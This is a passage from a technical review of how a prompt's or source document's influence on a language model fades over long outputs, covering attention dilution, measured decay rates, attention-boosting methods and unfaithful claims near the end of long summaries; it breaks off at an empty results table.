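Smaller models still have trouble with whole documents. *DOC2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on TED talks using BLEU, a 100-point score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Translating out of English, the model scored 25.9 on whole documents and 30.0 when it handled chunks of 256 to 512 tokens independently. Translating into English, it scored 35.5 on whole documents and 35.4 on chunks. Because chunking helped in only one direction, the model's skill in the language it is writing seems to matter as well as position in a long text.

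### Showing the source again

Cutting a document into independent chunks keeps both source and prefix short, but the model loses the context that keeps names, pronouns and tone consistent. Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, tried to combine the benefits of short chunks and document context. They first show the model the full source document, then ask it to translate one segment at a time, usually a paragraph. All earlier segments and translations stay in the conversation.

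They compared this with three alternatives, averaging the scores over 11 language directions. Each cell gives BLEU first, then COMET on a 100-point scale. Translations made in one pass have no COMET score because their segments don't line up with the source.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one pass | 20.8 / – | 20.7 / – | 32.0 / – |
| Each segment alone | 18.7 / 70.4 | 21.7 / 76.4 | 31.8 / 83.0 |
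| Segments in turn, earlier ones kept | 20.4 / 72.4 | 22.9 / 78.4 | 31.7 / 84.3 |
| Full source first, then segments in turn | 21.5 / 74.2 | 23.2 / 79.0 | 32.5 / 84.4 |

The full method had the best score in every column, but the gains were modest. It scored 2.5 BLEU points higher than one-pass translation for Llama and about half a point higher for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. Without the full source at the start, translating the segments in turn was slightly worse than one pass for the latter two models. Hu and colleagues used only automatic scores. They also found that one-pass translations of the ten longest documents were clearly shorter than the human versions, a sign of missing text, and that translating by segment reduced the shortfall.

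The method places each source passage directly before the point where its translation begins, but it does not shorten the prefix. By the last segment, the context contains as much of the model's own translation as it would after a single pass, and more source text, since every segment appears twice. The method may help because the relevant source is nearby and easy to find. It may also help because a model asked for one paragraph at a time is less likely to skip one. Scores broken down by position would help distinguish these explanations. If nearness to the source explains the gain, the gain should be largest late in a document and should remain after excluding the passages that the one-pass translation omitted.

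## How a prompt's effect fades when the following text is held fixed

In a decoder-only network, dilution can lower the source's attention share whatever the text is about. Xiang made the most detailed measurements of how this changes the source's effect, using one-sentence prompts in place of a source and following them with up to about 2,000 tokens of human-written text. The prompts' effect faded steadily, but more slowly than one would expect from the simplest arithmetic.

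### Dilution

Softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights by this formula:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Here s_j is the score of token j, and the sum runs over all visible tokens. If the scores are all equal, every token gets the same weight, and a prompt of P tokens followed by t others has an attention share of

P / (P + t)

A 500-token prompt then receives 50 percent of the attention after 500 further tokens and 5 percent after 9,500. Once the following text is much longer than the prompt, doubling its length roughly halves the prompt's share.

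Real heads attend unevenly, which changes the numbers a lot but not the shape of the curve. If the average value of e^s is C times as high for prompt tokens as for the rest, the prompt's share is CP / (CP + t). With C = 20, the same prompt's share is still 51 percent after 9,500 tokens and drops to 5 percent only after 190,000. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share must eventually fall in proportion to 1/t as long as C stays below some fixed limit. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) has a matching result for a single token when scores depend only on relative position. The token's weight falls each time the context grows, because every added token adds a positive term to the sum.

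These results allow for exceptions, because a head calculates new scores at every step. If the next word depends on the prompt, the head can raise C for that step. Dilution therefore describes a prompt's default share well, but not the share it could get at such a step.

By default, attention to a prompt does seem to follow the formula. Yang and colleagues put a short instruction such as "Very positive:" in front of text written by GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and found that attention to the instruction closely followed the curve k/(t + D), with k and D constant. (Attention to images also falls, by 26 to 80 percent over the course of a description in the eight models that *IKOD* (2025) covers.) The instruction also had less effect later in the text. With one control method, the first halves of 512-token texts scored 92.5 percent for matching the requested sentiment, and the second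 halves scored 74.9 percent. In 256-token texts, the scores were closer, at 94.3 and 91.8 percent. Attention and effect declined together, as one would expect if dilution weakened the instruction, but a small model's text also tends to drift for other reasons.

### Why the design of the network matters

Fu, Lam and colleagues argued in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) that dilution affects decoder-only networks but not encoder-decoders, which attend to the source through a separate softmax. The source's contribution fell for other reasons in the translation networks described in the previous section.

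Their theorem concerns sensitivity, meaning how much the output of an attention layer changes when one source vector changes slightly. They assume that every position has an equal chance of receiving attention. For a source of N tokens at step i, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ² the sensitivity is no more than

- C × (1/N + √ln(1/δ)) in an encoder-decoder
- C × (1/(N + i) + √ln(1/δ)) in a decoder-only network

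where C is a constant. The first term in each bracket is the uniform attention share of one source token, and only the second bound shrinks as the output grows.

The theorem proves less than it seems to, because its two upper bounds are almost the same. At 95 percent confidence, both contain a square-root term of about 1.22 that never shrinks, while 1/N is 0.05 for a 20-token sentence. Even a lower upper bound would not show that the sensitivity itself is lower.

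The experiments by Fu and colleagues are better evidence. When they added small random changes to the source vectors in trained networks, the effect on the attention output shrank from step to step in the decoder-only network but not in the encoder-decoder. In translation, the decoder-only network also produced the most words without a counterpart in the source, especially after step 50, although the rate stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent for every network. Adding an attention layer that attended only to the source raised the decoder-only network's average BLEU score over 13 translation directions from 30.45 to 31.57, close to the encoder-decoder's 31.86. The new layer also made the network about a fifth larger, so undiluted attention may not account for all of the improvement. All of these networks had fewer than 50 million parameters.

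The evidence is less clear at a larger scale. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at up to 8 billion parameters. On long texts, the encoder-decoder kept attending to nearly the same subset of input tokens throughout. The decoder-only network's predictions got worse much more abruptly once the text passed about twice the length it had trained on. Dilution of the input is unlikely to be the cause, because the decoder-only network deteriorated in much the same way whether it started from 1, 512 or 1,024 tokens of input, and a single token leaves almost nothing to dilute. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open.

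### Two prompts and one continuation

Attention share is a poor measure of how much of the prompt's information reaches a later token. To measure that, Xiang compared 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds: a sentence and a copy with one word replaced, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. The prompts averaged about 30 tokens.

Both prompts in a pair got the same continuation, a passage from Wikipedia, and Xiang repeated this with eight different passages. At each layer of the network, the internal vector for a token in one run minus the vector for the same token in the other gives the difference the prompt makes. Xiang took this difference in 16-token windows at doubling distances from the prompt and averaged it over the passages, which keeps only the part of the prompt's mark that is the same whatever text follows. Plotted on logarithmic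 axes, its size fell roughly along a straight line. That is the sign of a power law,

difference ∝ t^(−α)

where α measures how fast the prompt's mark fades. Each time t doubles, the difference is multiplied by 2^(−α). An α of 1 means that it halves with every doubling, as the share of a diluted prompt eventually does, and an α of 0 means that it doesn't fade.

The table gives α averaged over the four kinds of pair. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are openly available model families. "Untrained" means the same network with its random starting weights.

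| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last measured layer, untrained | Last measured layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.95 | – | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained networks and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. At α = 0.6, 64^(−0.6), or about 8 percent, of the difference at t = 16 remains at t = 1,024. At α = 0.36, the value for the last layer of untrained Pythia-160m, 22 percent remains.

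Training makes the prompt's effect fade faster. The reason is relay, in which a late token picks up information about the prompt indirectly, from the tokens in between. The first layer has no relay, because the continuation's tokens are still identical in both runs when they enter it. In the deeper layers of untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for most of the difference that remained late in the text, and it hardly faded. An untrained network averages over all its input, so traces of the prompt end up throughout the text. Within roughly the first billion tokens of training, the relayed part also began to fade over the course of the text.

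Larger differences between the two prompts had larger effects, but these faded at almost the same rate. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word. The continuation did affect the rate. When Xiang shuffled its sentences into random order, α for a one-word change in the last layer of Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang's untested guess is that coherent text gives the deep layers something relevant and recent to attend to in place of the prompt.

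The 8 percent figure is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, the method averages over passages, so the measured difference also shrinks if the prompt's effect just becomes more dependent on the text. Without that averaging, α in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. Second, the fading slowed in most layers of both Qwen models between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, so extending the straight line to 20,000 tokens would be risky. In the first layer of the smaller Qwen model, Xiang traced the slowdown to attention that swings about 30 percent above and below the 1/t curve.

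### The theorem

Xiang also proves that the difference cannot last forever. For a network with L layers, the difference after t tokens is

O(P (log t)^(L−1) / t)

meaning that it is at most a constant times this expression, where P is the length of the longer prompt.

The proof assumes ordinary softmax attention over all earlier tokens, so it does not cover networks whose heads attend only to a recent window. It also assumes that attention scores stay between some fixed limits −B and B, which follows from the way these networks rescale their vectors before computing scores. Finally, it assumes that those vectors never come too close to zero before the rescaling, which could otherwise greatly amplify a tiny difference. Xiang checked this last condition on the measured texts but did not prove it in general.

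The argument starts with the direct path. If attention scores lie between −B and B, no token can get more than e^(2B) times the weight of another. At the i-th token of the continuation, the prompt's attention share is therefore at most e^(2B) × P/(P + i). This is the dilution formula P/(P + i) multiplied by e^(2B) to allow for uneven attention.

The next step adds relay. Write d_l(i) for the difference at layer l and token i. Then

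d_l(i) ≤ K₁ × d_(l−1)(i) + K₂ × [average of d_(l−1) over tokens 1 to i] + K₃ × P/i

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ depend only on the network. The first term is what the token already had one layer down. The second is relay, since the token may attend to any earlier token in the continuation, each with its own trace of the prompt. The third is the direct path.

Applying this inequality layer by layer gives the result. Before the first layer the difference is zero, because the words are the same, so the first layer leaves only the direct term, which is proportional to P/i. At the second layer, relay brings in the average of P/1, P/2 and so on up to P/i, which is close to P × log(i)/i. Each further layer averages again and adds another factor of log(i), for L − 1 factors in all. A better proof couldn't remove these factors, because Xiang also solved a simplified network with uniform attention exactly,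 and the difference there has this form.

At the lengths anyone has measured, though, the bound is too loose to constrain anything. Its constant contains e^(2B). A slightly sharper version replaces 2B with the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token actually gives, but in the first three attention layers of trained Pythia-160m this gap was typically 17 or 18, and e^17 is about 24 million. The bound becomes useful only when t is far larger than the prompt length times that number, which for a 30-token prompt means hundreds of millions of tokens. The logarithms also matter, because in a 12-layer network (log t)^11 grows faster than t until about 60,000 tokens. The theorem therefore does not predict the measured α of 0.6, although that measurement is compatible with a limiting value of 1.

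The theorem also applies to one token at a time. It implies that, given the text so far, the prompt's direct influence on the next token eventually vanishes. But the sum of the limits on that influence keeps growing with each token, so many small influences could still have a noticeable combined effect over a long text.

### When the model writes the text itself

All five models that Xiang measured have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a one-sentence prompt is a poor stand-in for a long document. The most serious limit is that the continuation is unrelated to the prompt. A well-trained network gains nothing by consulting a prompt about rain in Paris while predicting a Wikipedia passage, but a model summarizing a report needs the report for every sentence. I expect a source's effect to fade more slowly when the text continues to depend on it, and the measurements can't rule that out. A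 preliminary run suggests otherwise, since α stayed within 0.1 of its usual value when the model had written the continuation from the prompt. But that run used small models and a few scene-setting prompts, and a story can soon move on from its opening scene.

Using an unrelated passage also blocks a second way for the prompt to affect later text. When a model writes freely, the prompt shapes the first words and those words shape the next ones, so the text can carry the prompt's influence forward without further attention to the prompt. Xiang tested this with 32 free continuations of each prompt in three sets of variants. A simple classifier then predicted which of two prompts a text came from, based only on which words occurred in the latest 32 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B or the latest 8 for Pythia-160m.

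After 512 tokens, the classifier still identified the prompt's language with 81 percent accuracy for Qwen and 84 percent for Pythia, where guessing gives 50. It could not detect a changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre. Yet when the continuation was held fixed, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. The best explanation is that the text itself preserved the language. Each French sentence makes another French sentence likely, so the text stays in the same language until it happens to switch, as 4 to 11 of the 32 Qwen texts did in each set.

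The negative half of this result does not show that the model has lost access to the information. A story that mentions snow in its second sentence may not mention it again in tokens 480 to 512, so the classifier would find nothing there, but the word is still in the prefix and the model can still use it. The test shows which properties of a prompt a model keeps expressing. For a fact from a document, it matters more whether the model wrote it down at all, and did so correctly.

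### A power law or a floor

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment in *Production and Perception in LLMs* and described the result with a different curve. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, using requests such as "Please write a poem about a rabbit". Then they fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt, either a rephrased request or a request to rate the poem, and measured how much each token's probability changed.

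This has two advantages over the Wikipedia passages: the model wrote the text, and the text is about the prompt's subject. The measure is also closer to reliance, because it uses token probabilities instead of internal vectors.

Switching to the rating prompt changed the probabilities most at the start of the poem, and the change shrank from there. Over positions 10 to 100, Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential decay toward a floor:

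y = 0.0427 × e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

Here y is the average change in probability, x is the position, and the floor of 0.0016 is the change that would remain however long the text became. They chose this form because they assumed that each new token removes a constant fraction of the prompt's remaining influence. With dilution, once the text is long, it is each doubling of its length that removes a constant fraction of that influence.

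The data can't establish that floor. At the fitted rate, the decaying part takes about 84 tokens to halve, so the fit covers little more than one halving. The 95 percent interval for the floor runs from 0 to 0.0165. When Marklová and colleagues repeated the experiment with more prompts, the same two prompts gave a floor of 0.018, eleven times the first estimate. Seven of the twelve pairings of a writing prompt with a rating prompt had a floor clearly above zero, often around 0.02, which is more than half the average change for those pairs. But a power law has a long, slow tail, which can look like a floor over 90 tokens.

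Dangal and Shakya describe attention in GPT-2 as falling exponentially with distance and then leveling off, but up to 50 tokens their figures also closely fit a plain inverse law. At distances of 10, 20, 35 and 50 tokens, attention was 48, 24, 14 and 10 percent of its level at 5 tokens, and the inverse law gives 50, 25, 14 and 10. The two descriptions differ more clearly at 80 tokens, where attention was 8 percent and the inverse law gives 6.

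Longer texts would show whether the effect follows a power law or decays exponentially to a floor. The exponential curve fitted to the poems falls from 0.041 at position 10 to 0.020 at position 100, and reaches its floor of 0.0016 by position 1,000. A power law through the same two points predicts 0.010 at position 1,000, about six times as much. If the true floor is nearer 0.02, the change will stay at 0.02 while the power law drops to 0.005 by position 10,000. An experiment could fit both curves to the first thousand tokens of very long texts and test which one better predicts the rest. It should use several models, since the shape of the decay may differ between them. The effect of a rating prompt converged toward that of a rephrased request in Llama, but not in gemma-2-9b-it or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

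In a network that meets the theorem's conditions, the difference must go to zero in the end, so a permanent floor is impossible. The difference could still plateau for a model's whole context length, and a user couldn't tell that plateau from a permanent floor.

### Giving the prompt more attention

If a prompt's effect fades because later tokens dilute the attention it receives, adding log((P + t)/P) to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens should stop the fading, where P is the number of prompt tokens and t is the number of tokens after them. If attention is otherwise uniform, this keeps the prompt's share of attention above one half at any length.

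When Xiang did this in trained Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last measured layer and from 0.56 to 0.11 in the sixth. Giving the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the Wikipedia passage lowered the last layer's α only to 0.53, so disturbing the network's attention in general doesn't explain the result. Xiang concludes that the fading requires dilution, which seems a little too strong to me, since a boost that grows with length could offset a decline from any cause. The experiment does show that the loss is reversible. The information is still in the prompt's vectors, and a network that attends to them more can use it.

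The boost makes other predictions worse. At full strength, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 percent. At half strength, it raised perplexity by only 2.6 percent and still lowered α in the last layer to 0.48.

Xiang then tried the boost on a practical task, instructing Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and having it generate 2,048 tokens. Without the boost, 31 percent of its texts were entirely in French, and with the half-strength boost 94 percent were. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84 percent to between 94 and 100 percent. However, a constant boost of the same average strength worked just as well for the larger model. If the benefit came from canceling dilution, a boost that grows with the text should have done better, so the larger model seems to have benefited simply from attending more to the instruction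 from the start.

As a side effect, the share of the larger model's texts that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Part of this increase comes from the test itself, which forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and much of the discussion was filler written after that point. In a test with eight-turn conversations and weaker boosts, the model discussed its instruction in the later turns no more often than normal. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78 percent to 84 or 91 percent, depending on the strength of the boost, but with 32 conversations per condition these differences could be due to chance.

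The idea of boosting attention is older than these measurements. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed split-softmax, a method for keeping chatbots to their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. It replaces π, the share of attention that a head gives those instructions, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 5 percent becomes 22 percent, and the share given to the rest of the context falls from 95 percent to 78 percent.

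Yang and colleagues tested a boost of nearly the same form as Xiang's on models of up to 13 billion parameters and texts of up to 512 tokens. For one control method on GPT-2 Medium, the boost raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment from 96.1 to 97.7 percent at 64 tokens and from 89.1 to 94.3 percent at 512. The gain was larger at the longer length, as expected if the boost counteracts dilution, but it came with a rise in perplexity from 21.7 to 33.7.

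The larger models behaved differently. Given the instruction "Very nontoxic:", LLaMA-2 13B produced text with an average toxicity score of 38.2 at 64 tokens and 36.5 at 512, so the instruction's effect did not appear to fade. The boost lowered both scores by about 3 points.

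## Unsupported claims near the end of long summaries

A prompt can lose influence over a model's internal vectors without the text getting worse, so the measurements above don't show whether faithfulness falls. Summaries of long documents allow a more direct check, because the model writes hundreds of words from a source that stays in the input, and every claim should trace back to that source. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) checked such summaries from beginning to end and found that for most models the last fifth was the least faithful. (*LaPA²*, discussed above, is by a different Yang and colleagues.) Several scoring methods show this drop, but some of it probably comes from how models end a text and has little to do with length.

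### Scoring a summary in fifths

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They also tested Llama on scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed and on US government reports. They asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words, and for long summaries whose requested length grew with the source, reaching 1,600 to 2,000 words for 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were usually shorter than requested. For 7,000-token sources, they asked for at least 1,400 words, and the four models averaged between 751 and 925.

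To score a summary, a language model first splits each sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim. An entailment model, which estimates from 0 to 1 how strongly a passage supports a statement, then compares each fact with every part of the source in turn, and the fact keeps its best score. Yang and colleagues cut each summary into five bins of equal length, average the scores in each bin, and calculate

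sensitivity = (average of the first four bins) − (last bin)

A positive sensitivity means faithfulness is lower at the end of the summary. For Llama-3.1-8B with 8,000-token sources, the reported faithfulness scores for the five bins are 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The first four average 0.7175, so the sensitivity is 0.7175 − 0.61 = 0.1075, or about 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

Those figures may belong to a different model. The paper's appendix lists the same row, and the rest of that table, under GPT-4o mini. It gives Llama's bin scores at 8,000 tokens as 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67, with a sensitivity of 9.0. The main finding still holds because both models get worse at the end, but they decline differently. Averaged over the eight source lengths in the appendix, Llama's scores are 0.73, 0.76, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.66, roughly level until a drop in the last fifth, while GPT-4o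 mini's fall throughout, from 0.75 to 0.71, 0.69, 0.67 and 0.62. A gradual loss of reliance on the source would look more like GPT-4o mini's curve than Llama's.

A score of 0.61 is an average of degrees of support, so it does not mean that 39 percent of the claims were false. Yang and colleagues also used FineSurE, a method in which GPT-4 compares each summary sentence with the source and names any error it finds. By that measure, Llama's long summaries of Wikipedia articles were 79 to 87 percent faithful overall, with no trend as the source got longer.

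### How general the fall is

For Llama's long summaries, the sensitivity measured with the entailment model was positive in all 32 combinations of collection and source length, ranging from 1.25 to 12.5 points. Mistral was the exception, with a sensitivity of zero or below at six of the eight source lengths and about 5 points at the other two. Its least faithful bin was often the first.

Yang and colleagues also rescored the summaries with MiniCheck, another model that checks claims against a document. They conclude that the fall is worse in long summaries than in short ones. Averaging their sensitivity scores over the eight lengths of Wikipedia article gives a less tidy picture:

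| Model | Entailment model, short | Entailment model, long | MiniCheck, short | MiniCheck, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Llama's late fall grows with summary length, and this mostly holds in the other collections. Across all four, its average fall on MiniCheck rises from 1.7 points in short summaries to 4.4 in long ones. But GPT-4o mini's fall is about as large in a 170-word summary as in a 900-word one, and Qwen has a late fall with some scoring programs but not others. Single results also vary widely (Llama's fall is 4.5 points with 4,000-token sources and 12.5 with 6,000-token sources), so differences of about a point mean little.

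This is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on output length, including dilution. If attention were uniform, a 7,000-token source would still receive about 97 percent of it at the end of GPT-4o mini's average short summary and about 85 percent at the end of its average long one. Both losses are small, and if dilution were the cause, the problem should be worse in the long summaries.

FineSurE supports the finding for Llama, whose long summaries had about twice as many errors in the last fifth as in an average earlier fifth. The last fifth had the most errors at all eight source lengths for Llama, but at only four for GPT-4o mini.

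Long summaries often contained repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, especially when the sources were longer. Yang and colleagues threw those summaries out, so the fall does not come from the breakdown Peng and colleagues saw in translations, where a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Excluding the repetitive summaries makes the comparison cleaner, but the scores then leave out some of the worst endings a user would see.

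### What the last sentences say

In one example from the paper, a summary of an article about the tennis player Sara Sorribes Tormo opens with a sentence giving her nationality, profession, and date and place of birth. The five facts in that sentence score between 0.87 and 0.96. The closing sentence praises her skill and perseverance, calls her a promising athlete, and describes her as an inspiration to current and aspiring players. Its seven facts average 0.47, and the claim that she inspires current players scores 0.11.

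The closing sentence is a compliment a model could attach to almost any young athlete, and it gets no dates or results wrong. Its low score is fair because the article apparently doesn't support the compliment, but a reader who hears that "hallucinations concentrate at the end" will probably imagine invented facts.

The scoring method may also score closing sentences too low. It scores each fact by its best match with a single part of the source, so a reasonable generalization drawn from five paragraphs may not match any of them well.

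*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found a similar pattern. It gave five models between 2 and 10 news articles or conversations and asked for a bulleted list of what they contained on a given subtopic. Another model then compared each bullet with a list of the points the documents were known to contain. In all five models, bullets further down the list were less likely to be correct, however many documents the model had been given. The pattern reversed at the very top of the list, because the first bullets were often general opening remarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" bullets.

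Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets and found that few of the errors were fabrications. In GPT-4o's summaries of news articles, none were. Of the errors in those summaries, 62 percent involved bullets that added nothing (including opening remarks and takeaways), 53 percent involved a failure to follow the instructions, such as straying from the subtopic, and 22 percent misrepresented a detail, with some errors counted in more than one category. The decline in quality toward the end of a summary is therefore at least partly a decline in usefulness, though the headline figure of up to 75 percent "hallucinated" content suggests a more serious problem.

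### Human-written summaries

Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries with human-written ones from the CNN/DailyMail news collection, choosing articles of around 2,000 tokens with long summaries. Llama's scores fell below 0.6 in the final segment, while the human scores dipped in the middle and recovered toward the end. This suggests that the fall does not come simply from summaries usually putting the main points first and lesser matters later, since the human summaries would then show it too.

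So a summary can stay faithful to the end, and the order of importance alone can't explain the fall in faithfulness. But the human summaries in that collection are bullet-point highlights that journalists attached to their articles, and such lists have no concluding sentence. The prompt asked the models for an "engaging" summary in a journalistic tone, which invites a conclusion. The fall could therefore still come from a habit of writing conclusions, and the comparison covers only one model and one collection.

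### The attention evidence

Yang and colleagues favor another explanation, that a model increasingly attends to its own text instead of the source. They divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the average for the last sentence was nearly four times the average for either of the others. In Mistral, whose summaries mostly don't become less faithful near the end, all three averages were similar. They also report that attention shifts toward generated text in most of the models, but not in Mistral.

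This is a correlation, and the detailed comparison behind it involves two models. Llama and Mistral differ in their training data, their fine-tuning and presumably their usual way of ending an essay, and any of these differences could explain both the attention pattern and the scores. The kind of sentence being written could also affect attention, since a model writing a closing sentence that sums up the summary would be likely to attend to the summary.

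In another test, closer to an intervention, Yang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with and without sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. They scored the results with MiniCheck. Without the window, average sensitivity rose from −0.2 to 2.7 points in long summaries and from −1.0 to 2.3 points in short ones. They interpret sliding windows as protective.

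If the decline comes from too little attention to the source, it is hard to see why sliding windows would reduce it, since a window can only limit which source tokens the model can attend to. Google's Gemma 3 uses sliding windows in most of its layers, yet the 12-billion-parameter version's scores still fell by an average of 4.8 points in long summaries. The Qwen result could also be noise, given how much the scores vary between source lengths.

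### Error propagation, long context and running out of facts

A rival account comes from work on answers written without any source. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each biography into atomic facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then against Google Search where Wikipedia failed. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at 500. For descriptions of 140 things other than people, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

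They then tested three possible causes on the biographies.

**Error propagation.** Exposure bias might cause early mistakes to lead to later ones, in which case errors should cluster. The fact after an unsupported one was slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but the link had nearly disappeared two facts later. Zhao and colleagues also changed the opening sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue. The changes cut the first sentence's accuracy from 97.1 to 83.0 percent, but the text after it was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent after the original opening.

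Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less accurate simply because it has already written more text, and found little effect. They had the model write a section of varying length on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career, and scored only the career section. It was 92.5 percent accurate after 100 words on early life and 92.3 percent accurate after about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, accuracy rose slightly as that section got longer.

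Accuracy might fall because of **facts exhaustion**, meaning that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to fill the remaining space with things it is less sure of. One test compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split evenly between two, combining the results so that each topic contributed the same number of words. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics for every pair tested. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5 percent with one topic at a time and 85.4 percent with both.

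Facts exhaustion was the only explanation not ruled out. It also fits the first experiment, in which accuracy fell from 97.1 percent in the opening sentence to 92.0 percent in the second. That early drop occurs because the opening of a biography contains the easiest facts, since little can have accumulated after only one sentence.

The test of the other two causes was not very demanding, though. Little in a biography depends on the subject's exact birthday, so getting it wrong is unlikely to cause many other errors, whereas a wrong figure at the start of a calculation could make the later steps wrong too. Also, 500 words is short by current standards.

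One of the paper's examples also fits the theory badly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly states that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version gives the correct date, February 2010, so the model had not run out of facts about the appointment.

The larger difficulty is applying this to summaries. There was no source document for the model to stop relying on, and the long-context test doesn't show whether 400 words of the model's own text would make it rely less on a report earlier in the context. Running out of facts doesn't easily explain the pattern in summaries either. An 8,000-token article contains far more facts than a 150-word summary can use, yet even short summaries become less well supported near the end.

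A model asked for a long summary of a narrow subject can run out of relevant material in the document, and there is some evidence that models keep writing when that happens. Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize a subtopic that the documents did not discuss, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79 percent.

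The simplest reading is that the fall in the summaries themselves has two parts. One appears at the end of summaries of any length and comes largely from concluding remarks. The other grows with length, and the clearest evidence for it so far comes from Llama. Comparing the same word position in summaries of different lengths would separate the two. For example, words 150 to 200 are the end of a short summary but an early stretch of a long one. If they score lower in the short summary, the ending is the cause. If they score the same in both, and scores in the long summary keep falling after that point but before its conclusion begins, length contributes to the fall.

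### Comparing answers of different lengths

Length also complicates comparisons between whole answers. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and give a model the passages they find. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and judged them by splitting each one into claims and checking these against the passages. One-sentence answers contained fewer claims to check than verbose ones, so a single unsupported claim lowers a short answer's score much more than a long one's.

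The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples from the study under the same instructions, its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5.1's (0.44). A gap between the average scores of short and long answers is therefore weak evidence that writing more makes a model less faithful.

The same caution applies to training, because a model can raise its share of supported claims by making fewer of them, and some training methods shorten answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a penalty for copying from the source cut Llama models' answers to between 56 and 89 percent of their original length. The paper's own method, authored-sentence credit, made answers longer on every collection held out from training. It still raised faithfulness in nearly every setting, by as much as 15.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B on a set of expert questions. Answers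 can evidently become both longer and more faithful, at least in models with that much room for improvement.

### Other results by position

Two results from 2026 do break errors down by position, but they disagree. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in hallucinations toward the end of model-written texts, some of which contained dozens of claims. Those claims were about the world in general, so the result is more relevant to Zhao and colleagues' biographies than to summaries.

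*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) studied 1,500 image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model that describes pictures. It found that the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose steeply over a caption, from 4.1 percent in the first claim to 6.8 percent in the second, 9.7 percent in the third and 17.9 percent from the fourth onward.

The captions averaged only 3.3 claims each, so dilution by a long prefix can hardly explain a fourfold increase. A better explanation is that the model runs out of obvious things to mention. It starts with the dog in the foreground and later mentions a cup on the shelf, which may not be there. The later figures also come only from captions that had a fourth claim, and the model may already have been padding those.

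### What reduces the fall

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, using 7,000-token Wikipedia articles. The last column is the plain average of the five bins.

| Method | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
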